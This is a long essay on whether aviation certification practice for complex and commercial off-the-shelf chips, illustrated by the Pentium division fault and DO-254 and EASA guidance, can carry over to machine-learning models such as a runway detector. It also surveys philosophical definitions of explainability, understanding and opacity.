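# Applying the explanation requirements of certified chips and cyber-physical systems to machine-learning models

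## Certification, assessors and systems that cannot be fully tested

Certification is how a public authority decides whether a product may enter service. Aviation has some of the most explicit rules for it. An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the authority's approval of a design, and modern designs contain processors and software that can behave in far more ways than anyone could test. Authorities still approve these designs, relying on written requirements, recorded development work, limits on use and safeguards outside the device. Companies now want approval for products that contain machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's instructions. Nobody can test everything a model might do either. Can authorities approve opaque models in the same way as opaque chips?

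### Who asks and who judges

The applicant is the company that asks for approval. Any interested person may apply for a type certificate under the US rules, which are reproduced in ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2024), course material from a trade association of aircraft repair stations. In practice, the applicant is nearly always a manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to grant approval in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe. Here, "assessor" means anyone who weighs the applicant's evidence, whether an official or an independent reviewer.

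Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with applicable requirements* (2024), the applicant must show that it meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and certify in a statement that it has complied. The applicable requirements are generally those in force on the day of application, plus any special conditions that the FAA prescribes, according to the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*. ARSA (2024) tells trainees that an applicant may fail to meet a provision if other factors compensate for it and give an equivalent level of safety. An aircraft cannot be certified if any feature makes it unsafe for its category.

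A type certificate therefore means that the authority has examined the applicant's case and found that the design meets the rules or achieves an equivalent result by other means. It does not guarantee that the design is free of faults or that anyone at the authority could explain how every part works. The authority also leaves applicants largely free to choose how to show compliance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the safety of airplane systems, describes one acceptable way and commits the agency to considering others.

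### Assurance levels and the billion-hour figure

The amount of evidence an applicant must provide depends on how much harm a failure could do. The applicant works out what would happen if each of the airplane's functions stopped or went wrong, and classifies the results by severity. Each class has a permitted probability of failure and, usually, a matching assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development work must be.

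| Assurance level | Class of effect | What the class covers | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
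| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |

To get the average, the applicant divides the number of times it expects the condition to occur over the life of all airplanes of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. A probability of 10⁻⁹ means once in a billion flight hours.

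The FAA explains in an appendix where that figure comes from. In the 1960s the British authority, working on the rules for Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one in ten million. Adding up every hazard to check that target proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service, but it warns against relying on the number alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

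Failure probabilities suit wear much better than design mistakes. Engineers can measure how often pumps wear out, but a design mistake is present in every copy from the first day. All the copies will go wrong on the same input, so installing a second one gives no protection. The FAA therefore separates failures from errors and addresses errors through "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effect, the more rigorous this work must be. For a chip's design, "level A" thus refers to an amount of checking, not to a measured error rate of less than one per billion hours.

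Nobody could. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out for NASA what such a measurement would take. They assumed a target of one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each, which implies a mean time to failure μ of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers who run n copies at once, replace those that fail, and stop at the r-th failure can expect to wait

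D = μ × r / n.

The shortest possible test stops at the first failure (r = 1), and it would take about 1.14 million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies. These figures assume a target ten times stricter than the FAA's billion hours. Testing to the FAA's target would still take more than eleven years with 10,000 copies running day and night, and a test that stops at one failure is statistically very weak.

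Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write the same program and combine the versions' outputs by voting. That helps only if the versions fail independently, which no feasible experiment can confirm at such low failure rates. Although the paper is about software, the basic calculation uses only inputs, outputs and time, so it applies equally to a chip's logic or a trained model.

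### Simple and complex hardware

For some devices, engineers can check everything the device does. DO-254, the aviation standard for electronic hardware published in 2000 by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, bases its main distinction on whether this is possible. It defines a device as simple if a comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. It classifies every other device as complex.

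The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), a circular that supplements the standard, lists what an applicant should consider before claiming that a chip is simple, including the number and simplicity of its functions and interfaces, whether the blocks of its design work independently, and how many separate clocks and internal states it has. A device made entirely of simple items may itself be complex. For a simple chip, the applicant defines the functions, verifies them completely and keeps the design under control, with much less paperwork than for a complex one.

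"Complex" in this sense means that a system cannot be tested completely. The FAA's circular on airplane systems uses the word for a system whose operation or failures are hard to comprehend without analytical methods. The agency adds that a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind, may have very complicated software, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. An assessor can therefore understand well how a device might fail without understanding much about how it works.

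### The Pentium division fault

The best-known fault to get past a chip maker's tests is in Intel's 1993 Pentium processor. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) reconstructs it from the silicon. The Pentium uses a version of long division that produces two binary digits of the answer per step. At each step, the circuit uses the leading bits of the divisor and of what remains of the dividend to look up the next digit in a table, then subtracts and repeats. The digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The table allows some slack, because the next digit can correct one that is slightly off. But five of the table's 2,048 cells held 0 when they should have held 2, and the method cannot recover from an error that large.

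The faulty Pentium chip rarely gave wrong division results, and the errors were usually far down the decimal places. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published by Gwennap in the trade journal *Microprocessor Report* in December 1994, gives an example. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should return the first number, but a faulty Pentium returned 4,195,579. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion operand pairs (1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰), which agreed with the more than a trillion test cases it ran. Intel's staff found the fault in mid-1994, after the company had been selling the chip for about a year. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician computing with prime numbers, found it independently that October. In December Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

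Complete testing of the Pentium was never possible, even for division, just one of its many instructions. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) counts about 2 × 10³¹ pairs of operands at double precision, the usual format for scientific work, ignoring sign and scale. A 100-megahertz Pentium could perform at most 220 billion divisions a day, by Gwennap's figure, so testing every pair would take it about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ years.

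Random testing could have found this fault, though. Pratt estimates that random divisions hit an error after about 75 minutes of continuous dividing, and an older processor could have supplied the right answers for comparison. Pratt's explanation for the missed fault is that people write tests for the parts of a design they believe the chip can reach. If the engineers thought those five cells were unreachable, nobody would have aimed a test at them. But random testing could miss a rarer fault. After a trillion random divisions without an error, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit still allows a fault rate of three in a trillion. A flight program that made a million random divisions an hour could then get a wrong answer about every 330,000 hours, far more often than once in a billion hours.

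The failure rate also depended on what people used the chip for. Division by numbers just below certain whole numbers, such as 2.9999995, failed about once in 200,000 tries. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which was selling a competing processor, estimated once in 24 days. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000 because the companies made different assumptions about which numbers users divide and how often. Gwennap thought IBM's reasoning fallacious because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, and Shirriff also largely sides with Intel. But neither company could know the true distribution of inputs, so the overall rate of one in nine billion was a poor guide to how often any particular user would meet an error.

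### What replaces complete testing

For complex custom chips, which applicants design for their own equipment, DO-254 and the FAA's supplement replace complete testing with a chain of recorded steps.

1. The applicant submits a plan that gives the chip's assurance level, classifies it as simple or complex, and describes the work to come.
2. Engineers write the requirements for the chip and validate them, which means checking that they are correct and complete. At levels A and B someone independent must do the checking. The FAA calls this set of requirements the cornerstone of the whole process.
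3. Designers turn the requirements into an outline and then into a detailed design, usually in a hardware description language, a kind of code that describes circuits. At levels A and B the applicant reviews the links between the detailed design and the requirements to show that the design covers them all. At level C it need only show that the design follows the applicable design standards.
4. Software tools convert the code into a physical layout. The applicant reads the tools' reports to confirm that they ran properly, and it may have to prove the tools themselves if nobody checks their output independently.
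5. Testers write test cases for each requirement. A reviewer confirms that each case suits its requirement and that the cases together cover the requirement completely.
6. Engineers verify the chip's timing across the range of temperatures, supply voltages and manufacturing variations that it will meet.

Levels A and B require further analysis. The applicant must write requirements for what the chip should do with abnormal inputs and at the edges of its operating range. It must also show that the tests derived from requirements have exercised the elements of the design, often by measuring which parts of the code ran in simulation. The applicant must explain any part that never ran. A test or requirement may be missing, or the part may not belong in the design.

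Traceability refers to the links between these steps. An assessor can trace any requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and the test that checks it, or trace a part of the design back to the requirement it serves.

The Pentium's divider shows the benefit of this, although Intel did not develop the chip under DO-254, which came years later. The top requirement would be that every quotient is correct to the last digit, which nobody can test exhaustively. The mathematics of the division method gives a lower-level requirement that the digit in each table cell lie within certain bounds. A computer can check all 2,048 cells in an instant. Given a proof that correct cells produce correct quotients, those checks can replace 2 × 10³¹ divisions of the kind Pratt counted. Engineers can substitute one for the other only because they know why each cell holds the digit it does.

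The same example shows where the chain can break. Intel attributed the fault to a script that dropped a few entries while copying the table into the chip. If so, comparing the finished table with its specification would have caught it. Shirriff does not believe this account, because he read the table off the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in exactly the pattern that a misplaced bound would produce. If he is right, the table matched a specification that was itself wrong, and all 2,048 comparisons would have passed. Only an independent reader in step 2 who asked whether the bound was right could have caught the error. Papers on this kind of division had already described the effect that Intel mishandled, so a well-read reviewer might have noticed.

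Measuring which code has run would probably not have helped, because there is nothing to run where an entry is missing. The FAA does not accept such coverage as evidence that the tests of the requirements are complete. Pratt also warns that once people have checked a proof by hand, everyone is reassured and nobody sees much value in a machine-checked one. Design assurance gives people several separate chances to notice a mistake, but they will still miss some.

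### A trained model in the same process

In one hypothetical system, a neural network finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera and passes the runway's position to a landing aid. The network runs on a multicore processor, a chip with several processing units that share memory and other resources. The applicant for certification buys the chip from a maker that does not disclose its full design.

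The early part of the process works well enough for this network. The network can miss the runway, report one that is not there, or put it in the wrong place, and these failures are as easy to list as those of the windshear system. The applicant can work out what each would do to the airplane and assign a level. In their survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) at Airbus and the University of Toulouse expect no change to the regulation itself for models that finish training before installation. They summarize the regulation as requiring systems to safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable conditions. But they find fault with the standards that tell an applicant how to show this.

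The difficulty starts with the requirements. Using runway detection as an example, Vidot and colleagues point out that no text or formal model can define every way a runway may look, given the weather, the light and the quirks of the sensor. Developers instead use millions of images and hope that these cover what the written requirement leaves out. The applicant then has to describe the conditions in which the detector will work and show that the images represent them properly. This is a different task from checking a list of requirements for gaps, and the dispute between Intel and IBM suggests that two reasonable-looking descriptions of use can differ widely.

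Traceability works less well for neural networks. A neural network is a long arithmetic expression with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and changes them in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the correct answers that people have attached to the images. No person chose the final values, and nobody can point to the parameters that serve the requirement to find a wet runway at dusk. Vidot and colleagues conclude that an applicant cannot use traceability to show that the implementation is complete. Measuring which parts of the network have run is not much use either, because in an ordinary network almost any single image uses almost every parameter.

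Without such links, the applicant has no equivalent of the 2,048 cells to check and must test examples instead. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms. Most of them are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody can specify exactly which ones are not noise.

The applicant has every parameter of the network and can run any experiment on it, but cannot see the design of the processor underneath, which the chip maker does not disclose. Even so, the applicant cannot give reasons for the network's parameters, as the maker's engineers presumably could for their circuits, because no such reasons exist. Vidot and colleagues look to explanation methods to restore some of the lost confidence where safety is at stake, and aviation authorities have begun to ask for explanations of trained models. An assessor could use an explanation in the same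 way as the bounds on the division table if it reduced an impossible number of trials to a manageable number of checks, and if someone could show that it was true of the network.

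## What it means for a person to understand a complex system

An explanation that satisfies one person can be useless to another. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives the example of a car's navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a traffic message about an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer could find the reason in the message log, but most drivers could not. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident would give them the same information in a form they could understand. An applicant's promise of an "explainable" system is therefore indefinite until the applicant names the people who should understand the system.

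### Explainable in what respect, and to whom

Bohlender and Köhl also helped write a definition of explainability that later authors built on. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues treat explainability as a quality that people can require of a system, like speed or security, and hope it will one day have a standard certification process. They call a system explainable if there is a way to produce an explanation, which they define as something that makes any representative member of a target group understand a certain aspect of the system in a certain context.

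Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and found that authors disagreed about which aspects, addressees, explainers and contexts count. After a workshop with philosophers and psychologists, they settled on a definition that leaves all of these open:

A system S is explainable in an aspect X, to an addressee A and in a context C, exactly when some explainer E can give A information that enables A to understand X in C.

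The aspect can be, for example, a model's parameters, its accuracy or the reasons for one decision. The context includes the task, the time pressure and the stakes. Chazette and colleagues note that explanations can endanger people by distracting them at a critical moment. A page on the runway detector's weaknesses may help an assessor at a desk but could distract a pilot just before landing. The explainer does not have to be the system itself. Bohlender and Köhl count a manual, which engineers write for a particular group of readers, as an explanation of what a system can do.

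They add that an explanation must not only exist in theory, but that somebody or something must be able to produce it. For example, a log of every adjustment made while training a neural network would be a complete record of how its parameters got their values. But unless someone can turn the log into an account that an assessor can follow, the network is not explainable to the assessor in that respect.

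Bohlender and Köhl admit that they have moved the difficulty from the word "explanation" to the word "understand", and they leave each field to work out what understanding is. They do insist that merely feeling that one has understood does not count. One could test whether engineers understand a bug by asking them to find and fix it after reading an explanation of it. The test is imperfect because an engineer who receives the finished fix can install it without understanding the bug.

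### Goals, and explanations from outside the system

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, August 2026) compares four earlier definitions and combines them. It takes from previous work by Schwammberger and others the idea that an explanation has a goal. The same explanation can serve one goal and fail another. For example, one that helps a driver decide whether to follow a detour may not help an assessor decide whether to approve the device that chose it.

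Leue and colleagues also weakened Köhl and colleagues' requirement that an explanation make people understand. It now only has to contribute to their understanding, because people usually come to understand over several exchanges. This fits certification, where an assessor can send questions back to the applicant, but it also means that an applicant can truthfully call a document an explanation even if it helps only a little.

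They separate the system that explains from the system it explains and give each its own context, and they present this change as new. In their example, Bob orders a coffee from a smart machine, gets nothing and gives up. Later he learns from an app on his phone that the machine was cleaning itself. A system that explains itself while running is then the special case in which the two systems are the same. Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed another system or a human expert to do the explaining, so it is mostly the second context that is new. The second context is useful because an assessor reads about a landing in the rain while sitting in an office, possibly years before the landing takes place. Unlike Bob, who needs to know about one past event, the assessor needs to know about a whole class of events that haven't happened yet.

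The wording of the new definition is slightly inaccurate. Read literally, it makes the phone app the "explainable system", but the list of requirements in the same paper uses "explainable" for the coffee machine, which is the usage that matters to an assessor.

At the end of the paper, Leue and colleagues tighten the definition again: the information must be provably correct and measurably helpful. Their two imagined traffic scenes illustrate this demand more than they test it. Ruling out false explanations is sensible, and Bohlender and Köhl had already done so by distinguishing faithful explanations from made-up stories, but requiring proof is much more demanding. Leue and colleagues want explanations that people can deduce from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, yet they concede that models of the surroundings always simplify. Any account of when the detector can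 no longer pick out a runway involves weather and light, so on a strict reading it could never qualify. An assessor could instead ask the applicant for a true account, with evidence that it is true.

### The definition applied to the runway detector

The hypothetical landing aid needs at least two explanations, because the network and the processor under it raise different questions.

| Part of the definition | Neural network | Bought-in processor |
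|---|---|---|
| Aspect | When the network will miss or misplace a runway, and why | How late a result can arrive when the other cores are busy |
| Addressee | An assessor who knows aviation standards and some machine learning | An assessor who specializes in airborne hardware |
| Explainer | The applicant's engineers, with analysis software | The applicant's engineers, with the chip maker's documents |
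| Information | Training conditions, test results, analyses of what in the image drives the output | Manuals, lists of known faults, timing measurements |
| Context of the explanation | A review before approval, with time for questions | The same |
| Context of what it explains | Approaches in every kind of light and weather for which the applicant wants approval | The full range of temperature and workload |
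| Goal | To decide whether the evidence fits the assurance level | The same |

The people best able to explain the processor work for its maker, which is not the applicant and may not want to help. The applicant's own engineers are available to answer questions about the network, but they have to find out what it does by experiment, much as an outsider would.

The choice of audience also matters. Bohlender and Köhl refer to a "representative" member of the target group, someone with the group's typical knowledge. Machine learning is new to certification, so an explanation that only a specialist could follow might satisfy the definition for one assessor but not for another.

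### Understanding and justified belief

An assessor does not have to understand a device for its own sake. The assessor needs good grounds for believing that it works. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, build this into a definition of trustworthiness. A system is trustworthy to a person in a context if and only if

A person understands a complex system in a given context when the system works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing that it does, if they came to believe it.

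Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, and people can have it without good reason. One of the two conditions can also hold without the other. Someone who bought a Pentium in early 1994 had fair grounds for believing that it divided correctly, since a reputable maker had tested it and nobody had reported a fault, but it sometimes divided incorrectly, so condition (a) failed. An applicant with a trained model may face the reverse problem, where the model works properly but nobody is yet in a position to know it.

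Kästner and colleagues hold that justification depends on the reasons a person has available, so a system can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. In their example, a new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to a friend, an oncologist who has no insight into it. Their definition does not say that justification must come from insight, and they describe an accurate explanation only as one plausible way to provide it. A well-run clinical trial could also give the oncologist good grounds. A strict reading of the example, in which insight is required, would rule out most certification, because assessors routinely approve devices whose inner workings they have never seen.

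They also warn against judging explanations by whether they raise people's trust. Several experiments found that explanations left trust unchanged or lowered it. People may have already trusted the system completely, failed to follow the explanation, or learned from it that the system had a problem, which for an assessor is a success. Ferrario and Loi's *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* connects justified belief in a system's trustworthiness with how much people need to monitor it in use, so the quality of the justification matters in practice.

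How much a person must know to understand a system is harder to settle. Leue and colleagues hold that a person understands a system to some degree if they have at least one of a range of abilities, from recognizing the content of a piece of information to designing the system. Creel sets a higher standard in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, pointing out that leading philosophical accounts of scientific explanation require identifying a system's parts and how they affect one another, not just seeing its inputs and outputs. The higher standard is more useful here because it distinguishes understanding a system from having access to its design and from being able to predict its behavior, both of which are easily mistaken for understanding.

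### A complete diagram

A person can have the full circuit diagram of a processor and still not know what the processor does. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (Speith, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes how a finished chip design goes to the factory without the labels, comments and hierarchy that showed its designers what each block was for. The paper cites an Apple chip with 114 billion transistors. Someone with that chip's diagram would have complete access to the circuit and, with enough computing time, could simulate it to get the right output for any input, one case at a time, but still have no idea what it was for.

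Creel similarly argues that understanding software requires knowing how the code as written produces the result, not just being able to read the code. Facchini and Termine likewise classify lack of access as only one of several kinds of opacity in AI systems.

Access is still useful because it lets people make checks they could not make otherwise. Shirriff could spot the Pentium's missing table entries on the silicon because he knew the division method. Someone with the same images who didn't know the method would have seen nothing wrong. Like that person, the applicant can read the network's parameters but doesn't know the method they implement.

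### Correct predictions without reasons

A test pilot who has watched the runway detector for years might be able to predict what it will do before each approach, including when it will lose the runway in low sun, even without knowing why. On the abilities account, this already counts as some understanding. It is also useful, because if the pilot is right about low sun, the authority could forbid the detector's use in those conditions even if nobody knows what goes wrong inside the network.

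However, we rely on the pilot because of a record of past successes, which has the same limits as any other test record. If the pilot has been right 3,000 times in a row, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit still allows one wrong prediction in a thousand approaches, and even that holds only if future approaches resemble past ones. Similarly, someone who predicted that the Pentium would always divide correctly would almost always have been right, and would have had no reason to suspect the few divisors with which errors were far more common. If they had known about the empty cells, they could have worked out which divisions to try.

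The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Creel quotes, recommends giving up the demand for transparency when opacity cannot be eliminated, and improving the system by trial and error. Creel accepts that a record of success matters a lot. But often people can tell that a computer's result is wrong only by seeing how it was produced. A runway detector's results are easier to check than most, because a surveyor can establish where the runway is, but the number of situations to check is still a problem.

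### A team in which nobody understands the whole

Complex products usually depend on teams whose members each understand only a part. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) call this epistemic dependence, meaning that each person relies on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to judge. Programmers rely on others in a similar way whenever they use someone else's software library without reading its code.

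Creel's analysis suggests that knowledge of a complex system might divide into three kinds. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. A person can have one of these without the others. Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who found the Pentium fault, could have known his algorithm and every line of his code and still got a wrong answer, because the fault was in the hardware.

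Whether the team as a whole understands the landing aid depends on the definition used. Köhl and colleagues require any representative member of the target group to understand what is being explained, so the landing aid is explainable to the team only part by part. Chazette and colleagues might allow the addressee to be a group, but they propose measuring understanding with questionnaires and usability tests, which people take individually.

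Justified belief is easier for a team to achieve. The person who signs the approval can have good grounds without understanding everything, provided that they have reason to rely on each specialist and that someone has checked how the parts fit together. A team can easily overlook the second condition. According to Creel, Humphreys asks that every step of a model be acceptable both individually and in combination with the others. In the landing aid, the network specialist may know that a runway position is useless if it arrives late, and the processor specialist may know that another program can delay it. If neither tells the other, no one sees the danger, even though together they know enough to see it. Written requirements and traceability exist partly to pass such facts between specialists.

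Mann and colleagues think that people may have to accept epistemic dependence as a necessary evil, and that deferring to experts works only where institutions are trustworthy. Creel is more hopeful, concluding from the different kinds of transparency that people can still aim for the kind their task requires when full transparency is impossible. This is partial transparency, in which an assessor can inspect or understand some of a system's design and behaviour but not all of it.

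### Three sources of opacity

An assessor should ask for different things depending on why the system is opaque. In her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine-learning algorithms: companies keep some things secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to follow the rest, and machine learning optimizes over very many dimensions at once, which is not how humans reason.

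Speith and colleagues find that three sources of opacity in machine learning have counterparts in microchips. The first is secrecy. Designers and manufacturers disguise their circuits to protect their intellectual property, and governments add to the secrecy by shielding their own chips while demanding openness about foreign ones. The second is lack of expertise, which affects even some specialists, since only a few companies and agencies can physically inspect a modern chip. The third is the opacity of machine learning itself, which resembles that of the software that turns a designer's code into a circuit. This software uses approximate search methods, some of them based on AI, and for complex designs it produces a different circuit on every run.

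The comparison works well for secrecy and expertise but less well for the nature of the method. The circuits differ from run to run, but all are meant to implement the same code, and an engineer can check each one against it. A network that finds runways has no such code. Its parameters also vary between training runs, but the lack of a description to compare them with is a much bigger obstacle than the variation.

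Mann and colleagues extend the list to eight sources of opacity: complexity, representations foreign to humans, missing skills, missing tools, lack of resources, epistemic dependence, lost knowledge and deliberate concealment. Knowledge is lost when the last people who understood an old system retire, as has happened with business programs written in COBOL. They suggest asking first whether someone is concealing the system, and then whether it is opaque even to experts.

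Some information about the processor is secret, but a contract, a law or reverse engineering could in principle bring it out. The chip would still be too complex for one person to grasp, though there is presumably a team whose members can each explain a part. Nobody is hiding anything about the network from the applicant, yet even experts find it opaque, mainly because of its complexity and foreign representation. Forcing the applicant to disclose more would address neither cause. The network may have learned something that people would recognize, such as the edge of a runway, but store it as a pattern of numbers spread over thousands of parameters. Researchers can then try to match the pattern to the familiar idea. The network may also respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to a human, in which case people would have to invent a new concept or make do with an approximation. Mann and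 colleagues add that where the stakes are high, it may be best to choose a model that people can follow from the start.

### Explainable hardware

Speith and colleagues propose "explainable hardware" as a remedy for opaque chips. They argue that explaining only the software does not make a system explainable if the system includes its hardware. Their framework identifies five groups with an interest in a chip: designers, manufacturers, the integrators who build it into larger systems, policymakers and watchdogs, and end users. Certification assessors would belong with the watchdogs. The framework also lists eight goals these groups may have: safety, accountability, debuggability, legal compliance, security, verifiability, trustworthiness and trust.

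There were no established methods for explaining hardware, so Speith and colleagues collected five existing practices that give people information about chips. These practices provide different things in terms of the distinctions above.

| Practice | What it involves | What it mainly gives people |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted manufacturing | Making chips in domestic factories | Grounds for believing that nobody tampered with them |
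| Standards and certifications | Checking chips and processes against a minimum | Grounds for believing that they meet it |
| Open hardware | Publishing designs, tools and methods | Access |
| Testing and verification | Simulation, tests and formal proofs | Grounds for believing that the chip works |
| Physical analysis | Examining the chip itself, sometimes destructively | Access, and data on its behaviour outside normal limits |

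None of these is an explanation in the sense the framework adopts from Chazette and colleagues. A buyer learns from a certificate that somebody has checked the chip, and may be right to rely on it without understanding the chip any better. Most of the framework concerns justified belief, and stating this explicitly would make it clearer.

To try out the framework, Speith and colleagues surveyed 18 hardware experts online. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how important each goal is to each group, how applicable each practice is to each group, and how useful each practice is for each goal. They thought manufacturers have little need for explanations, since a factory can check the quality of chips without understanding them. They considered open hardware and trusted manufacturing well suited to fostering trust and trustworthiness, but of limited applicability to anyone except manufacturers.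 Speith and colleagues see a possible mismatch with European policy, because both practices are part of the strategy behind the European Chips Act, the EU's programme for its semiconductor industry. For end users, the participants rated safety, trust and trustworthiness as relevant but found no practice even moderately applicable. Standards and certifications scored highest, with a mean of 2.6.

The survey by Speith and colleagues shows that people can fill in the framework and that its categories make sense to them, but it is poor evidence of what an assessor needs to know about a chip. The researchers recruited participants from their own professional networks and through those people's contacts. Most participants worked in design and manufacturing, so experts were guessing what end users need, as the paper acknowledges. The three questions required 105 separate ratings, and the median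 participant finished the whole survey in 19 minutes, which leaves about eleven seconds per rating.

### From AI to hardware, and from certification to AI

The framework applies ideas from AI and software to hardware. Its definition comes from work on software, and its account of opacity comes from work on machine learning. For the future, Speith and colleagues suggest borrowing methods developed to explain AI models. One is the counterfactual explanation, which states how an input would have to change for the output to change. They imagine integrators using it to check whether a chip matches its original design. Another is LIME, which varies an input slightly many times, records the outputs and fits a simple model that holds only near the original input.

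LIME would probably add little to ordinary testing. Even with the Pentium's error-prone divisors, only about one division in 200,000 failed, so someone who varied the input 5,000 times would have had about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding an error. LIME's simple model would probably have smoothed that error away, because chips fail at isolated points and the model describes the general trend around a point.

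Other work starts instead from certification and examines what machine learning would have to supply. Examples are the survey by Vidot and colleagues and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The white paper adopts a general definition of an explanation as a set of statements that clarifies the causes, context and consequences of some facts. It notes that this definition leaves communication aside, so the definition does not specify who the explanation is for. In the white paper's account, an explanation depends on what people already know about a domain and supplies new knowledge that they need to validate a hypothesis.

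That suits an assessor's work quite well. The applicant might claim that the detector finds runways by their edges and markings, not by the mown grass beside them. An explanation would have to give the assessor a way to check this claim, whose truth does not depend on who reads the explanation. The definition of Chazette and colleagues adds that this particular assessor must be able to follow the check.

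Köhl and colleagues' long-term aim is to certify explainability itself, which is different from using explanations as evidence in this way. A detector that misses wet runways could pass a test of explainability if the applicant explained clearly when and why it misses them. The assessor would then understand the detector well and have good reason to refuse to approve it for use in the rain.

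## Approving bought-in processors whose design is not disclosed

The processor that runs the runway detector is a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) chip, which the applicant buys as it is. Its maker supplies a data sheet with limits on temperature, voltage and clock speed, a user manual that describes the functions and settings, and errata, which list known design faults and workarounds. The maker does not supply the circuit design, the requirements its engineers worked from, or the records of their reviews and tests. Without these, the applicant cannot trace a requirement through the design to a test, which it would do for a custom chip. *Final Report for System-Level Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (Berthon, Mutuel and Marchand, 2020), written at the electronics company Thales for the FAA, calls such a chip a black box, meaning that its users can control the inputs and observe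 the outputs but have only a limited description of what happens in between.

Chip makers have little reason to disclose more, because aviation is a small part of their market. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Airborne Electronic Hardware Issues and Emerging Solutions* (Condra, Horan and colleagues, 2017) covers a project that brought together aircraft makers, equipment suppliers and the FAA. The paper reports that chip makers design, check and modify their chips without regard to aerospace users, and that aerospace cannot do without the chips.

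DO-254 has only a short passage on bought-in components. The current European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), adds eight objectives (COTS-1 to COTS-8) for chips at assurance levels A, B and C. EASA says it added them because many components that were separate when DO-254 appeared in 2000 now share one chip. Engineers could often measure the signals passing between the separate components, but users of the chip cannot reach those connections. The FAA helped to write the guidance and issued its own version in 2022. According to EASA's *Regular update of AMC-20* (2020), 33 organizations sent 420 comments on the draft, and none of them opposed it.

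### Choosing the chip and keeping track of it

Under COTS-1, the applicant decides whether the chip is complex. For a custom chip, it would examine the design and count features such as internal states. The design of a bought-in chip is not disclosed, so EASA provides criteria that an engineer can apply using the manual. A chip is complex if it has several functional elements that can interact, a significant number of modes, and settings that change how data flows and how functions share resources. A chip with advanced data processing, advanced switching or more than one processing unit is always complex, so the landing aid's multicore processor is too. The applicant must include functions it does not intend to use in the assessment, and must give reasons if it classifies a borderline chip as simple.

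The other seven objectives apply only if a chip is classed as complex. Berthon and colleagues think that a choice between two classes is misleading because complexity is a matter of degree, and there is no accepted way to measure it. A 2017 report for the FAA found that microcontrollers, which combine a processor with memory and other circuits on one chip, vary too widely for a single method to easily determine which checks each one needs.

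COTS-2 makes up for the applicant having no development records and no control over production. The applicant must have a process for selecting chips, qualifying them and recording which version it uses, and must have access to the manual, the errata and news of the maker's changes. At levels A and B, it must also consider the chip's maturity and deal with any risks it finds.

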